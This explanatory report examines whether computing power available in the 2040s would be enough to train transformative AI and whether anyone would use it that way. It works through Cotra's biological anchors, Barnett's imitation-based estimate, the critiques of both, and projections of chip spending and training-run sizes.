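# Computing power in the 2040s: whether it would be enough for transformative AI, and whether it would be used that way

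## The question and the argument behind it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. To estimate when it might arrive, forecasters have often compared the computation needed to train such a system with the computation a company or government could afford in a given year. The best-known comparison, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that training such a system would likely become affordable around mid-century. Even if computing power were sufficient by the 2040s, the comparison alone does not show whether anyone would use it to train and run a transformative system.

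### Units and terms

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measure the amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure how fast hardware does it.

Training is the process that produces an AI model. A neural network starts in a random state and makes guesses about examples, and after each guess the training program adjusts the network's internal values to improve similar guesses. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's lay account of Cotra's report, describes this as a massive amount of trial and error. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10^26, the highest figure in Epoch's database according to Our World in Data.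 That is an increase of between three and four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in six years.

Such figures are rough. The notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* give error bounds ranging from a factor of 3 for the best-documented models to a factor of 31 for speculative estimates. About half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger run than GPT-6 Astra's may already have happened.

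Inference is running the finished model. By a common rule of thumb, a language model performs about two FLOP per parameter (an adjustable internal value) for every token, or fragment of a word, it produces. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so each token took about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. The model had to produce hundreds of billions of tokens before inference had used as much computation as training.

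Price-performance is the number of FLOP that a dollar of hardware delivers. At an illustrative 10^18 FLOP per dollar, a billion dollars buys a training run of 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the recent improvement in the price-performance of AI chips at 49 percent a year, which doubles it every 1.7 years.

Better algorithms have much the same effect as more chips. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the FLOP, the same chips can do the work of three times as many. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a stated year. A run of 10^27 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as those of 2026 therefore counts as 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 terms. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, apply the same multiplication to the whole stock of AI hardware. They multiply annual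 factors of 1.5 for cheaper computation, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for better algorithms to get growth of about 11 times a year, which they round down to 10. They warn that the uncertainty in each factor compounds along with the growth.

### Four premises

Cotra asked in which year the computation needed to train a "transformative model" might become "attainable for an AI development project", in the wording that Epoch AI gives in its 2022 summary of the report. This is a question about means. Getting from an answer to the prediction that someone will build transformative AI in the 2040s takes an argument with four premises:

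1. Some amount of training compute would suffice for transformative AI, given the algorithms of the time.
2. By the 2040s, at least one actor could command that amount.
3. Nothing else that the project needs would be missing.
4. An actor able to do it would do it.

Premises 1 to 3 concern capacity, and premise 4 concerns choice.

The requirement and the supply meet in a single inequality. Let R be the training compute that would suffice with 2020 algorithms, A the efficiency gain in algorithms since then, P the FLOP that a dollar buys, and S the dollars that one actor spends on the run. The actor has enough when

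S × P × A ≥ R.

As an invented example, if R were 10^30 FLOP, a billion dollars would be just enough at 10^19 FLOP per dollar, with algorithms a hundred times as efficient as those of 2020. Much of the dispute over dates is about the values of these four quantities, and R is by far the least certain.

Cotra argues that a finite R exists by treating the human brain as proof that a physical system can be generally intelligent with a limited amount of computation. Karnofsky says the objection he hears most often is that today's methods cannot learn everything a person learns, no matter how large the model or how long the training. He replies that a need for breakthroughs would make the forecast too early only if scientists could not achieve them over several decades. This is a fair reply, but if new ideas must come first, then computing power was not the only thing missing, and the argument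 depends on premise 3.

Karnofsky calls premise 3 the assumption that "computing power is the bottleneck". The history of the field gives it some support, since many of the methods behind modern AI became competitive decades after they were invented, once researchers had more computing power to run them on. Epoch AI also notes in its summary that FLOP are convenient because people can count them, whereas data and algorithms have no standard unit. That convenience is a reason to start with computing power, but it isn't evidence that computing power limits progress. A developer also has to hire researchers and run experiments. Karnofsky thinks the most important requirement may be a way to set up the trial and error so that a model gets a huge number of tries at the task that matters, and he allows that this could be prohibitively difficult.

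The numbered premises don't fully separate capacity from choice. The S in the inequality stands for money that somebody decides to spend. Cotra projects "willingness to spend" and caps it at one percent of the output of the largest national economy, though states at war have spent far more than that on things they cared about. The supply side of the standard comparison therefore already contains a guess about what people will want, and premise 2 includes part of premise 4.

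Developers have also sometimes declined to do a larger training run when they had the means for one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* concludes that OpenAI could have scaled up GPT-5's training further but probably chose not to, because that would have taken longer and the company was under market pressure to release the model. OpenAI's total spending on research computing was rising at the time, and it did not repeat the choice with its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

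Which premise fails affects how quickly the obstacle to transformative AI could be removed. If no actor can command enough computing power, the obstacle stays until someone builds more chips. If an actor has enough but declines to use it, the result is a hardware overhang, which is existing computing power that nobody is using for the most capable AI but that its owners could quickly turn to that purpose if they changed their minds.

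### Three meanings of "available"

People who call computing power "available" may mean that it is installed somewhere in the world, that one actor could afford it, or that a developer has assigned it to one training run. These three amounts differ greatly.

Installed capacity is the computing power of all working AI chips, whatever their owners do with them. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world total at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The five developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half.

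OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, so their computing power is limited by what they can afford and what others are willing to rent to them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity in December 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison, and its commitments for computing in 2026 at roughly $50 billion.

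The amount assigned to a single run is smaller still. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work). Those chips were newer and faster than H100s, but even if each matched two or three H100s, they made up a minority of the fleet. The rest was used for other work. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing about equally between inference and research and development, and in 2024 most of the research portion went to experiments rather than final training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* considers an earlier time, when OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs. One run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months, which Epoch AI's Josh You thought "would be pretty irresponsible"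 for a company with users to serve.

Treating installed capacity as training compute therefore overstates the size of the likely training run by a factor of ten or more. Premise 2 requires only that one actor could afford the necessary compute. Premise 4 covers whether that actor would assign it to a training run. Installed capacity sets the upper limit, and it would become the relevant figure if a government requisitioned chips or a single company bought most of the supply.

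### What counts as transformative

The value of R depends on the system that the computation is supposed to produce, and forecasters have aimed at different targets.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI by its consequences, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Others soon used the term more loosely. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) found that some writers used it for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others for something much more drastic. Open Philanthropy published a note stressing that it meant an extremely large change, well beyond what people usually mean by a fourth industrial revolution.

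Cotra kept the definition by impact. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the podcast AXRP, she explained that it specifies what people care about, the effect on the world, and deliberately leaves everything else open, including whether a machine has feelings. She conceded that it isn't concrete. There are also reasons to prefer it to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), usually defined as software that can do whatever a human can. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* points out that the AGI definition doesn't specify which humans the software has to match, and that a collection of narrow programs might change the world before any single general one appeared.

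Cotra's calculation required something a developer could train, so she defined a transformative model as a single model that would have at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution if many copies of it were run. A model could therefore meet this definition on the day its training ended, before it had any visible effect. Karnofsky's later and more specific version, "PASTA", is AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advance.

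Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, use a much stricter standard, taken from an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They require AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and is deployed at scale by 2043. They interpret human cost as $25 an hour, which must cover inference, any robot bodies the work requires and a share of the training cost. They list impressive achievements that would not qualify, including conversational agents as intelligent as humans that write well-cited scientific papers but need outsized computing resources to run.

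These definitions would lead to different conclusions if AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers, and wrote most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, while economic growth stayed ordinary.

This is not transformative AI by Karnofsky's 2016 definition, because no transition on the required scale has happened. It falls far short of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition, because most paid work lies outside mathematics and programming, and a good part of it is manual. It comes closer to PASTA, since proving theorems and writing code are large parts of research, but PASTA requires automating all of the work, including choosing the problem and running the laboratory. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own office in November 2026,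 and none met the standard it sets for an employee.

Ordinary growth is only weak evidence that Cotra's transformative model does not yet exist, because large effects take time to show. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is deployed and when society begins to change measurably. They note that sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, but add that software spreads faster and that the old gaps may not hold. If a capability can exist well before its effects appear, nobody can tell from growth figures alone whether the existing models would transform the economy if people ran enough copies of them for long enough.

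The choice of definition also changes which resource matters. The argument about PASTA or a transformative model centres on the training run, which hardly appears in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate. Their computing steps concern the hourly cost of inference and the production of chips and power, and their other steps include cheap robots and the avoidance of war. Their figure of 0.4 percent therefore does not measure whether anyone could afford Cotra's training run, and a reader could accept both forecasts without contradiction.

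### Why the 2040s

This report considers the 2040s because forecasts from the early 2020s placed transformative AI in or near that decade. Cotra's median was about 2050, Open Philanthropy's contest used 2043, and a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave 2047 as the median year for machines that outperform humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, with some heads of laboratories expecting AGI within one to four years.

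If those newer estimates are roughly right, transformative AI will arrive before the 2040s, and the amount of computing power available then will have little bearing on whether it arrives. The question matters mostly if progress stalls or someone holds it back. Sarma and colleagues write that this could happen through a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation. These would affect different parts of the argument. A plateau would suggest that the training requirement is higher than forecasters thought, or that something besides computing power is missing. Scarce chips or scarce money would limit the supply of computing power. Backlash and regulation would affect whether people choose to use it for transformative AI, but the chip industry might keep growing. In that case, the 2040s would begin with a large overhang of computing power,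 and only premise 4 would still be in doubt.

Nobody can therefore settle the question by extrapolating 2026 growth rates to 2045. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2040, that would be evidence that one of the premises had failed for a decade or more, and anyone forecasting the years after 2040 has to state which one.

The stricter definitions are a partial exception, because AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work done by robots, would take time to deploy. It could still be a prospect for the 2040s even if research had never slowed. In the survey that gave the 2047 estimate, the estimate for full automation of labour was 2116. Under these definitions, the computing power would be needed mostly for inference, to run such systems across a whole economy for less than human wages.

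## How much computation training would take

R, the training compute that would be enough to produce a transformative model, cannot be measured because nobody has trained one. Forecasters have estimated it mainly by comparing AI with the human brain and by extending the measured relation between training compute and performance far beyond existing models. The best-known estimate of each kind is centred between 10^32 and 10^35 FLOP and is uncertain by several orders of magnitude in each direction.

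### The computing speed of a brain

Neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic, so the brain's speed cannot be measured directly in FLOP/s. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated what speed would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and relied mostly on modelling the brain's mechanisms. The human brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second. At one FLOP per signal, this comes to 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Modelling each signal in more detail raises the figure.

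Carlsmith found a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is required below 10 percent. As a check, he scaled up from artificial systems that already do some of the work of the retina or the visual cortex. He gave this less weight, partly because it is unclear what the visual cortex does and the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He also calculated an upper limit from the brain's energy use, since physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information.

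These are all estimates of how much computation would be enough. The minimum could be much lower, because the most efficient way to do a task may be very different from the brain's. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, adds that neuroscientists have no consensus and that the experts he reached may have leaned toward low figures.

Computers were already fast enough in 2020, but the software was missing. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer from that year, ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, faster than Carlsmith's whole plausible range. In machine learning, developers produce software by training it, which takes far more computation than running it. One of Carlsmith's examples is an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

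### From speed to training compute

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, set out to estimate the training compute for a model that runs about as fast as a brain, using the algorithms of 2020. Her main formula is

Training FLOP = F × H × N.

F is the computation the model does in one subjective second, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, and N is the number of training examples. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in a second. According to Epoch AI, a language model processes about three or four words of text in that time.

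Cotra gets 10^16 FLOP/s for F by starting from 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplying by ten, because she expected the designs of 2020 to be less efficient than evolution's.

N depends on the number of parameters, so Cotra estimates that next. In typical neural networks, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations per input. She expects a transformative model to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second to keep up with human speech, reading and reactions. Each parameter would then account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second. She uses about 30, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, roughly 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.

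Larger models need more training examples. Learning theory suggests that the number of examples N should grow in proportion to the number of parameters P, while published measurements had found that N grows as P raised to a power anywhere from 0.37 to 1.39. Cotra's central estimate is N = 1,700 × P^0.8.

### Horizon length

The horizon length, H, is the amount of experience it takes, on average, to find out whether a small change to the model helps. It is about a second for a model that predicts the next word of a text, but it could be years for one that learns by writing novels and is graded only on the finished book. Each example takes F × H FLOP, so a horizon ten times as long means training takes ten times as much computation.

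Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. She noted that machines learn slowly. GPT-3 was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained for 400,000 subjective years, while professional players need only a few. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Natural selection produced that ability in animals over generations of months or years, and telling which of two models learns better may take a similar amount of experience.

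There are several ways around this. People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, much as parents praise children for doing homework. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain them together. Some skills also carry over from short tasks to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes, but it beat strong human players in games of about 20 minutes because its fast tactical play made up for its mediocre strategy.

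Most real tasks mix long and short horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. Cotra illustrates this with a model in which a fraction q of the training examples goes to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to horizons of 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Nobody knows the right value of q, and moving from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the training requirement by more than five orders of magnitude.

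Cotra therefore divides the range into three. Short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, medium horizons from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and long horizons from about a working day to 32 years. The medium case goes as follows in round numbers:

1. The brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, and the tenfold penalty makes F equal to 10^16.
2. At about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, the model has 3 × 10^14 parameters.
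3. It needs 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10^14, examples. That is roughly two for each parameter.
4. The middle of the medium range is 8.8 hours, or 3.2 × 10^4 seconds. The examples together contain 2 × 10^19 subjective seconds, about 650 billion years of experience.
5. Multiplying by F gives 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

Cotra's median for this case is lower, about 3 × 10^34. She ran the formula on probability distributions instead of single central values. The difference is less than a factor of 10, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the horizon length.

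### The six anchors

The three horizon ranges give three of Cotra's six "biological anchors", which are different estimates of how much computation it took to produce a human mind. She assigned each anchor a probability of describing the minimum computation needed to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What it compares training with | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
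| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^27 (10^28 after adjustment) | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized model with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A model as fast as a brain, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized model with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
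| Long horizon | A brain-sized model with feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because models in 2020 needed many human lifetimes of data to learn much less than a person does.

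She distrusted the result because it implied a good chance that some company could already have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, and no company had done so. She therefore ruled out, for every anchor, requirements below the 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar, and gave less weight to those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28.

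For the genome anchor, Cotra supposes that researchers could search for a compact recipe, as evolution did, instead of adjusting every connection in a brain-sized network. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes. A model with that few parameters, running at 10^16 FLOP/s, would do more than ten million operations per parameter every second, which is far from how anyone builds neural networks.

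Cotra tests this idea by estimating the cost of training a model that learns new video games as fast as a person and is between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size. Her usual formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, and if only that many parameters mattered, training would cost under $3 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build such fast learners, which she took as substantial evidence against the anchor.

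She called the long-horizon case a "naive default" that errs on the cautious side. She thought the shortcuts described above would probably reduce the horizon to hours or days, so she gave the medium anchor the most weight. She acknowledged that these weights depend on intuitions that differ from person to person.

### An estimate without the brain

In 2023, Matthew Barnett wrote a compute-based framework for Epoch AI that does not rely on biology. It starts from the idea that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model must be about as competent as the expert. If a model's mathematics papers were clearly worse than a mathematician's, a good judge could tell them apart by the flaws.

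Barnett estimates the training compute needed from measurements of how language models get better at imitating text as training compute grows. Let D be the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge about whether a model or a person wrote the text. A judge who wants odds of k to 1 before deciding needs about ln(k) / D tokens. If D is 0.001 and the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, that is about 4,600 tokens. People are worse judges than the ideal, so Barnett multiplies this length by a "slowdown" factor. He then chooses the length over which a model must pass for a human and finds the training compute that makes D small enough.

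For text longer than an average scientific paper, he estimated that training would take less than about 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He treated this as a soft upper bound, since developers may find ways to reach competence that take less computation than perfect imitation. The estimate also errs on the low side because the measurements come from general internet text, and he suggested adding perhaps two orders of magnitude for more complex material.

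Barnett's distribution is centred near 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and has a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude, so roughly two-thirds of the probability lies between 10^29 and 10^35. Barnett used judgement to go from the upper bound down to 10^32. One critic argued for a still lower figure, about 10^29, because they considered imitation a wasteful way to train. Barnett gave 10^29 FLOP about a 15 percent chance of being enough.

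Barnett's figure is closer to Cotra's than it looks, because it assumes the algorithms of a later year. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 10^32 FLOP in 2023 terms is about 3 × 10^33 in 2020 terms, one order of magnitude below her medium-horizon anchor. The two also had different targets. Barnett's test for transformative AI was mainly a 30 percent jump in world output or energy use, and he defined the requirement as the size of the largest training run in the year before. The rough agreement is mildly reassuring, because the methods share little except a reliance on trends in machine learning. It is less reassuring than it would otherwise be because Barnett knew Cotra's result when he made his adjustment.

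*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* asks, without using formulas, what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more computation, and how likely it is that some of it would be transformative. A trillion times GPT-3's training compute is about 10^35 FLOP, so this is close to asking whether Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is high enough. The thought experiment lets people who reject the comparison with brains say what they believe about R, though it doesn't measure anything.

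### Whether the brain is a guide at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, rejected Cotra's whole method. He argued that brains and machines use computation too differently for an estimate about one to constrain the other. Evolution found the brain by blind search, but human researchers can use their understanding of a problem, so a designed mind might need far less hardware than an evolved one. He also expected that someone would discover a different way to build AI well before the 2050s, and that no smooth trend in efficiency would capture the discovery.

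Karnofsky argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerns assumptions that Cotra explicitly does not make about how transformative AI will be developed. She doesn't claim that developers will copy the brain, and she counts an anchor as correct if any training run using about that much computation works, whatever its design.

If transformative AI could be built with a design that needs much less computation, the anchors cannot show the earliest date at which someone could build it. They could still show when computing power would be ample. That is more useful to know for the 2040s, because the exact minimum hardly matters if supply exceeds a sound upper estimate. But any upper estimate based on the anchors may be too low, since Cotra's weights leave a 10 percent chance that even the evolution anchor is.

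In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander revisited the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He found that no new paradigm had replaced scaling neural networks and that progress could still be measured in training compute, as Cotra expected. But Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI sooner than she did.

A reply on LessWrong disputed the first point, arguing that letting models reason at length before they answer was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since it brought large gains without a matching increase in training compute. Alexander had considered the same change and thought it too small to matter across so many orders of magnitude. The reply does expose a weakness in the idea of a fixed requirement, because if longer inference can replace some training, R depends partly on how much users will pay to run the model.

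In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a narrower criticism from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, about the penalty Cotra applies because machines are less efficient than brains. Her reference points included dialysis machines compared with kidneys, solar panels compared with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a computer chip. They suggested that human designs were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than nature's, though she used a penalty of only one order of magnitude. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons have little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

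The requirement is supposed to apply to 2020 algorithms, and forecasters then subtract the progress made since. If the starting figure isn't tied to a particular year, they cannot know how much to subtract. The formula also magnifies any error in the penalty. A model that does ten times as much computation per second has ten times as many parameters and needs about six times as many examples, so its training compute rises about 60-fold.

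Cotra could make one check on her estimates in 2020, by comparing them with that year's models. Her estimates implied that those models should have been much less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees, and she saw no obvious conflict with how they behaved. But a language model is hard to compare with a bee, and such a check could miss an error of one or two orders of magnitude.

### Nematodes and averages

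The evolution anchor became a symbol of what critics disliked about the method. Cotra calculates it by multiplying the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by the computation per second of all animals alive at any one time. Tiny animals did most of that computation. She assumes 10^21 individuals performing 10,000 FLOP/s each, based on nematodes, which are very small worms. That comes to 10^25 FLOP/s, slightly more than all the human brains alive today, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period.

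The LessWrong reply argued that this should have stopped the exercise. It said that the computation done by individual worms has no bearing on how humans evolved, and that Cotra's decision to keep the figure showed that her way of generating estimates was no longer connected to reality.

Cotra uses the nematode to represent humanity's ancestors, which had tiny nervous systems for much of the period. But her population figure comes from an entire phylum of modern worms, and she thinks evolution's populations were far larger than an efficient search would need. She says she spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other. She used it mainly as an upper bound, assigning a 90 percent chance that the amount of computation it implies, or less, would be enough.

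The estimate of evolution's total computation looks safer as an upper limit in 2026 than it did in 2020. Cotra noted that the computation behind AlphaStar amounted to less than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar was plainly more capable than the first animals with neurons. GPT-6 Astra's training run amounts to less than a day of evolution, even with a generous allowance for better algorithms since 2020.

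Alexander's defence is that the strange anchors make little difference because the highest and lowest cancel out. A forecaster who kept only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would, he says, get nearly the same result. The weights in the table support him. If they are added up from the lowest anchor, the running total reaches half in this medium-horizon case, even if the evolution anchor and the "none of these" row are both left out.

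The LessWrong reply compares this to an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5 percent but also gives a 10 percent chance each to the return of Christ and the arrival of helpful aliens. The two extremes may cancel out, but a prime minister would still doubt the other 80 percent of the forecast. The author argues that multiplying five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, typically gives a result that is wrong by a factor of less than five. But if one of the guesses has no connection with reality, neither does the result, and averaging it with similar results adds no knowledge.

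The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Alexander shows that the median holds up arithmetically when the odd anchors are removed, but not that the medium-horizon anchor is right. That anchor still depends on Carlsmith's brain estimate, a loosely supported penalty and a guess about horizon length. The LessWrong author accepts that Cotra was hedging between rival hypotheses, not averaging repeated measurements of one quantity, but objects that hedging works only if the method that produces the hypotheses is sound. The nematode figure is a reason to doubt that method, but it doesn't show that the brain-sized anchors are baseless, since they rest mostly on other evidence. The weights are best read as one careful person's beliefs in 2020, and an independent method such as Barnett's is more informative than any reweighting.

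### What the largest runs show about the lower end

Developers have since tested the hypotheses that require the least computation by carrying out training runs of the required size. GPT-6 Astra's run, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly equals the lifetime anchor's original median of 10^27. Astral Codex Ten uses a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, taken from Epoch AI's figures. At that rate, six years of progress make the run equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, well above both the original median and the adjusted median of 10^28.

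No transformation has followed GPT-6 Astra, but the model is too new for that to be strong evidence. GPT-4 gives a lower but firmer minimum. Its developers used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2022, equivalent to perhaps 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2020 terms, and people have had more than three years to put it to use. Requirements below 2 × 10^26 FLOP are now very hard to defend. For requirements between that level and about 10^30 FLOP, the evidence is mostly that the newest models still fail at some things, such as meeting Epoch AI's standard for an employee. These failures make such requirements less likely but don't rule them out.

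Alexander goes further and says the short-horizon anchor is ruled out too. He relies on measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, of how long a task can take a human before models fail at it half the time. By early 2026, models could handle tasks far longer than a few seconds, and in November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours. He concludes that a horizon of seconds is not enough, because models had passed it without becoming transformative.

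This confuses two meanings of "horizon". METR's is the length of the tasks that a finished model can do, while Cotra's is the amount of experience needed during training to tell whether a change helped. Cotra thought the short-horizon anchor might turn out to be right if short-horizon training carried over to long tasks, and a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word but can do a day's work is an example of that. Developers now also train models on longer tasks with delayed feedback, which weakens the example, but it still supports the anchor more than it counts against it. The anchor's median of 10^31 FLOP is more than ten times GPT-6 Astra's run in 2020 terms, so no known training run has tested it yet.

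## How far physical computing power can grow by the 2040s

Premise 2 is that by the 2040s at least one actor could have enough computing power to train transformative AI. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed, but how many FLOP an actor can perform depends on chips, money and electricity. If the rapid growth in budgets ends around 2028, the largest affordable training run would probably use 10^31 to 10^32 FLOP by 2045, which is ten thousand to a hundred thousand times the 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP used to train GPT-6 Astra.

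### Two ways to calculate the size of a run

A buyer can start from what the hardware costs:

Training FLOP = cost of the hardware × FLOP/s per dollar × utilization × running time.

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, considers a system that might exist in 2028. It would cost $140 billion, including buildings and networking, and each dollar would provide about 10^11 FLOP/s, giving the system a top speed of about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. A run of three and a half months at 40 percent utilization, meaning that the chips average 40 percent of their top speed, would perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

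Romeo Dean, a forecaster who models the supply of AI chips, suggested starting from the factories instead:

Training FLOP = area of AI chips produced × FLOP/s per unit of area × share used in the run × utilization × running time.

Both formulas give the same answer for a completed run, but they can mislead a forecaster in different ways. Dollars per FLOP can change for reasons unrelated to engineering, such as a chip seller accepting a lower profit. The factory version avoids this problem, but it requires a guess about how much of the world's supply one developer will get.

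Running time is the easiest factor to increase. A developer who wants to finish by a certain date can start earlier and run for longer, but has to use older hardware. If the computing power the developer can buy grows g-fold a year, the best running time is 1 / ln(g) years. That is about nine and a half months at 3.55-fold growth and three years at 1.4-fold growth, so the best run gets longer as growth slows. Progress in algorithms favours shorter runs, because a developer can't easily change methods halfway. Stretching a run from three and a half months to a year would still provide a one-time gain of more than threefold in its size.

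### How earlier projections have fared

Cotra's 2020 projection combined the price of computing with how much a buyer would spend on a single training run. She assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every two and a half years. She also assumed that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached a cap of one percent of the largest economy's output.

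These assumptions give about 10^27 FLOP for 2026, close to the size of GPT-6 Astra's run. Cotra's estimates of the two factors, budget and FLOP per dollar, were less accurate than their product. On Nesov's figures, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, costs about $55,000 including its share of the data centre. Over three years at 40 percent utilization, it would provide roughly 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, about three times what Cotra assumed for 2026. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would then cost around $550 million in hardware time, well below her projected budget. That figure excludes electricity, staff and failed attempts.

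In 2022 Epoch AI's researchers extrapolated training compute directly, without projecting spending and the price of compute separately. Training compute had been doubling about every six months, and they assumed that between 2030 and 2040 it would return to its older pace of doubling every 20 months, or about 1.5-fold growth a year. The fast growth did continue, and Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But between GPT-4 in 2022 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the compute used in the largest known training run grew only about 2.6-fold a year. Developers don't publish figures for many of the newest models, so the real slowdown may be smaller.

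In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters (people with unusually good records in such tournaments) gave their own figures for 2050. They expected spending on the largest training run to grow far more slowly than Cotra did, but budgets since then have been much closer to her assumption.

### The argument for a slowdown

According to Nesov, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which together ran at 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. By 2024 the leading systems had about 100,000 H100s, ran at 10^20 FLOP/s and cost $4 billion to $5 billion. For 2026 he expected a site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips at a cost of $22 billion to $28 billion. Its speed of 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s would be about 160 times that of the 2022 system, which is 3.55-fold growth a year.

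Most of this growth came from higher spending. Between 2024 and 2026, the cost of a leading system rose about 2.35-fold a year, while computing power per dollar rose only 1.4-fold a year. If costs kept rising at that pace, the 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and the 2030 system would cost $770 billion. By about 2036, a single system would cost as much as a year of world economic output.

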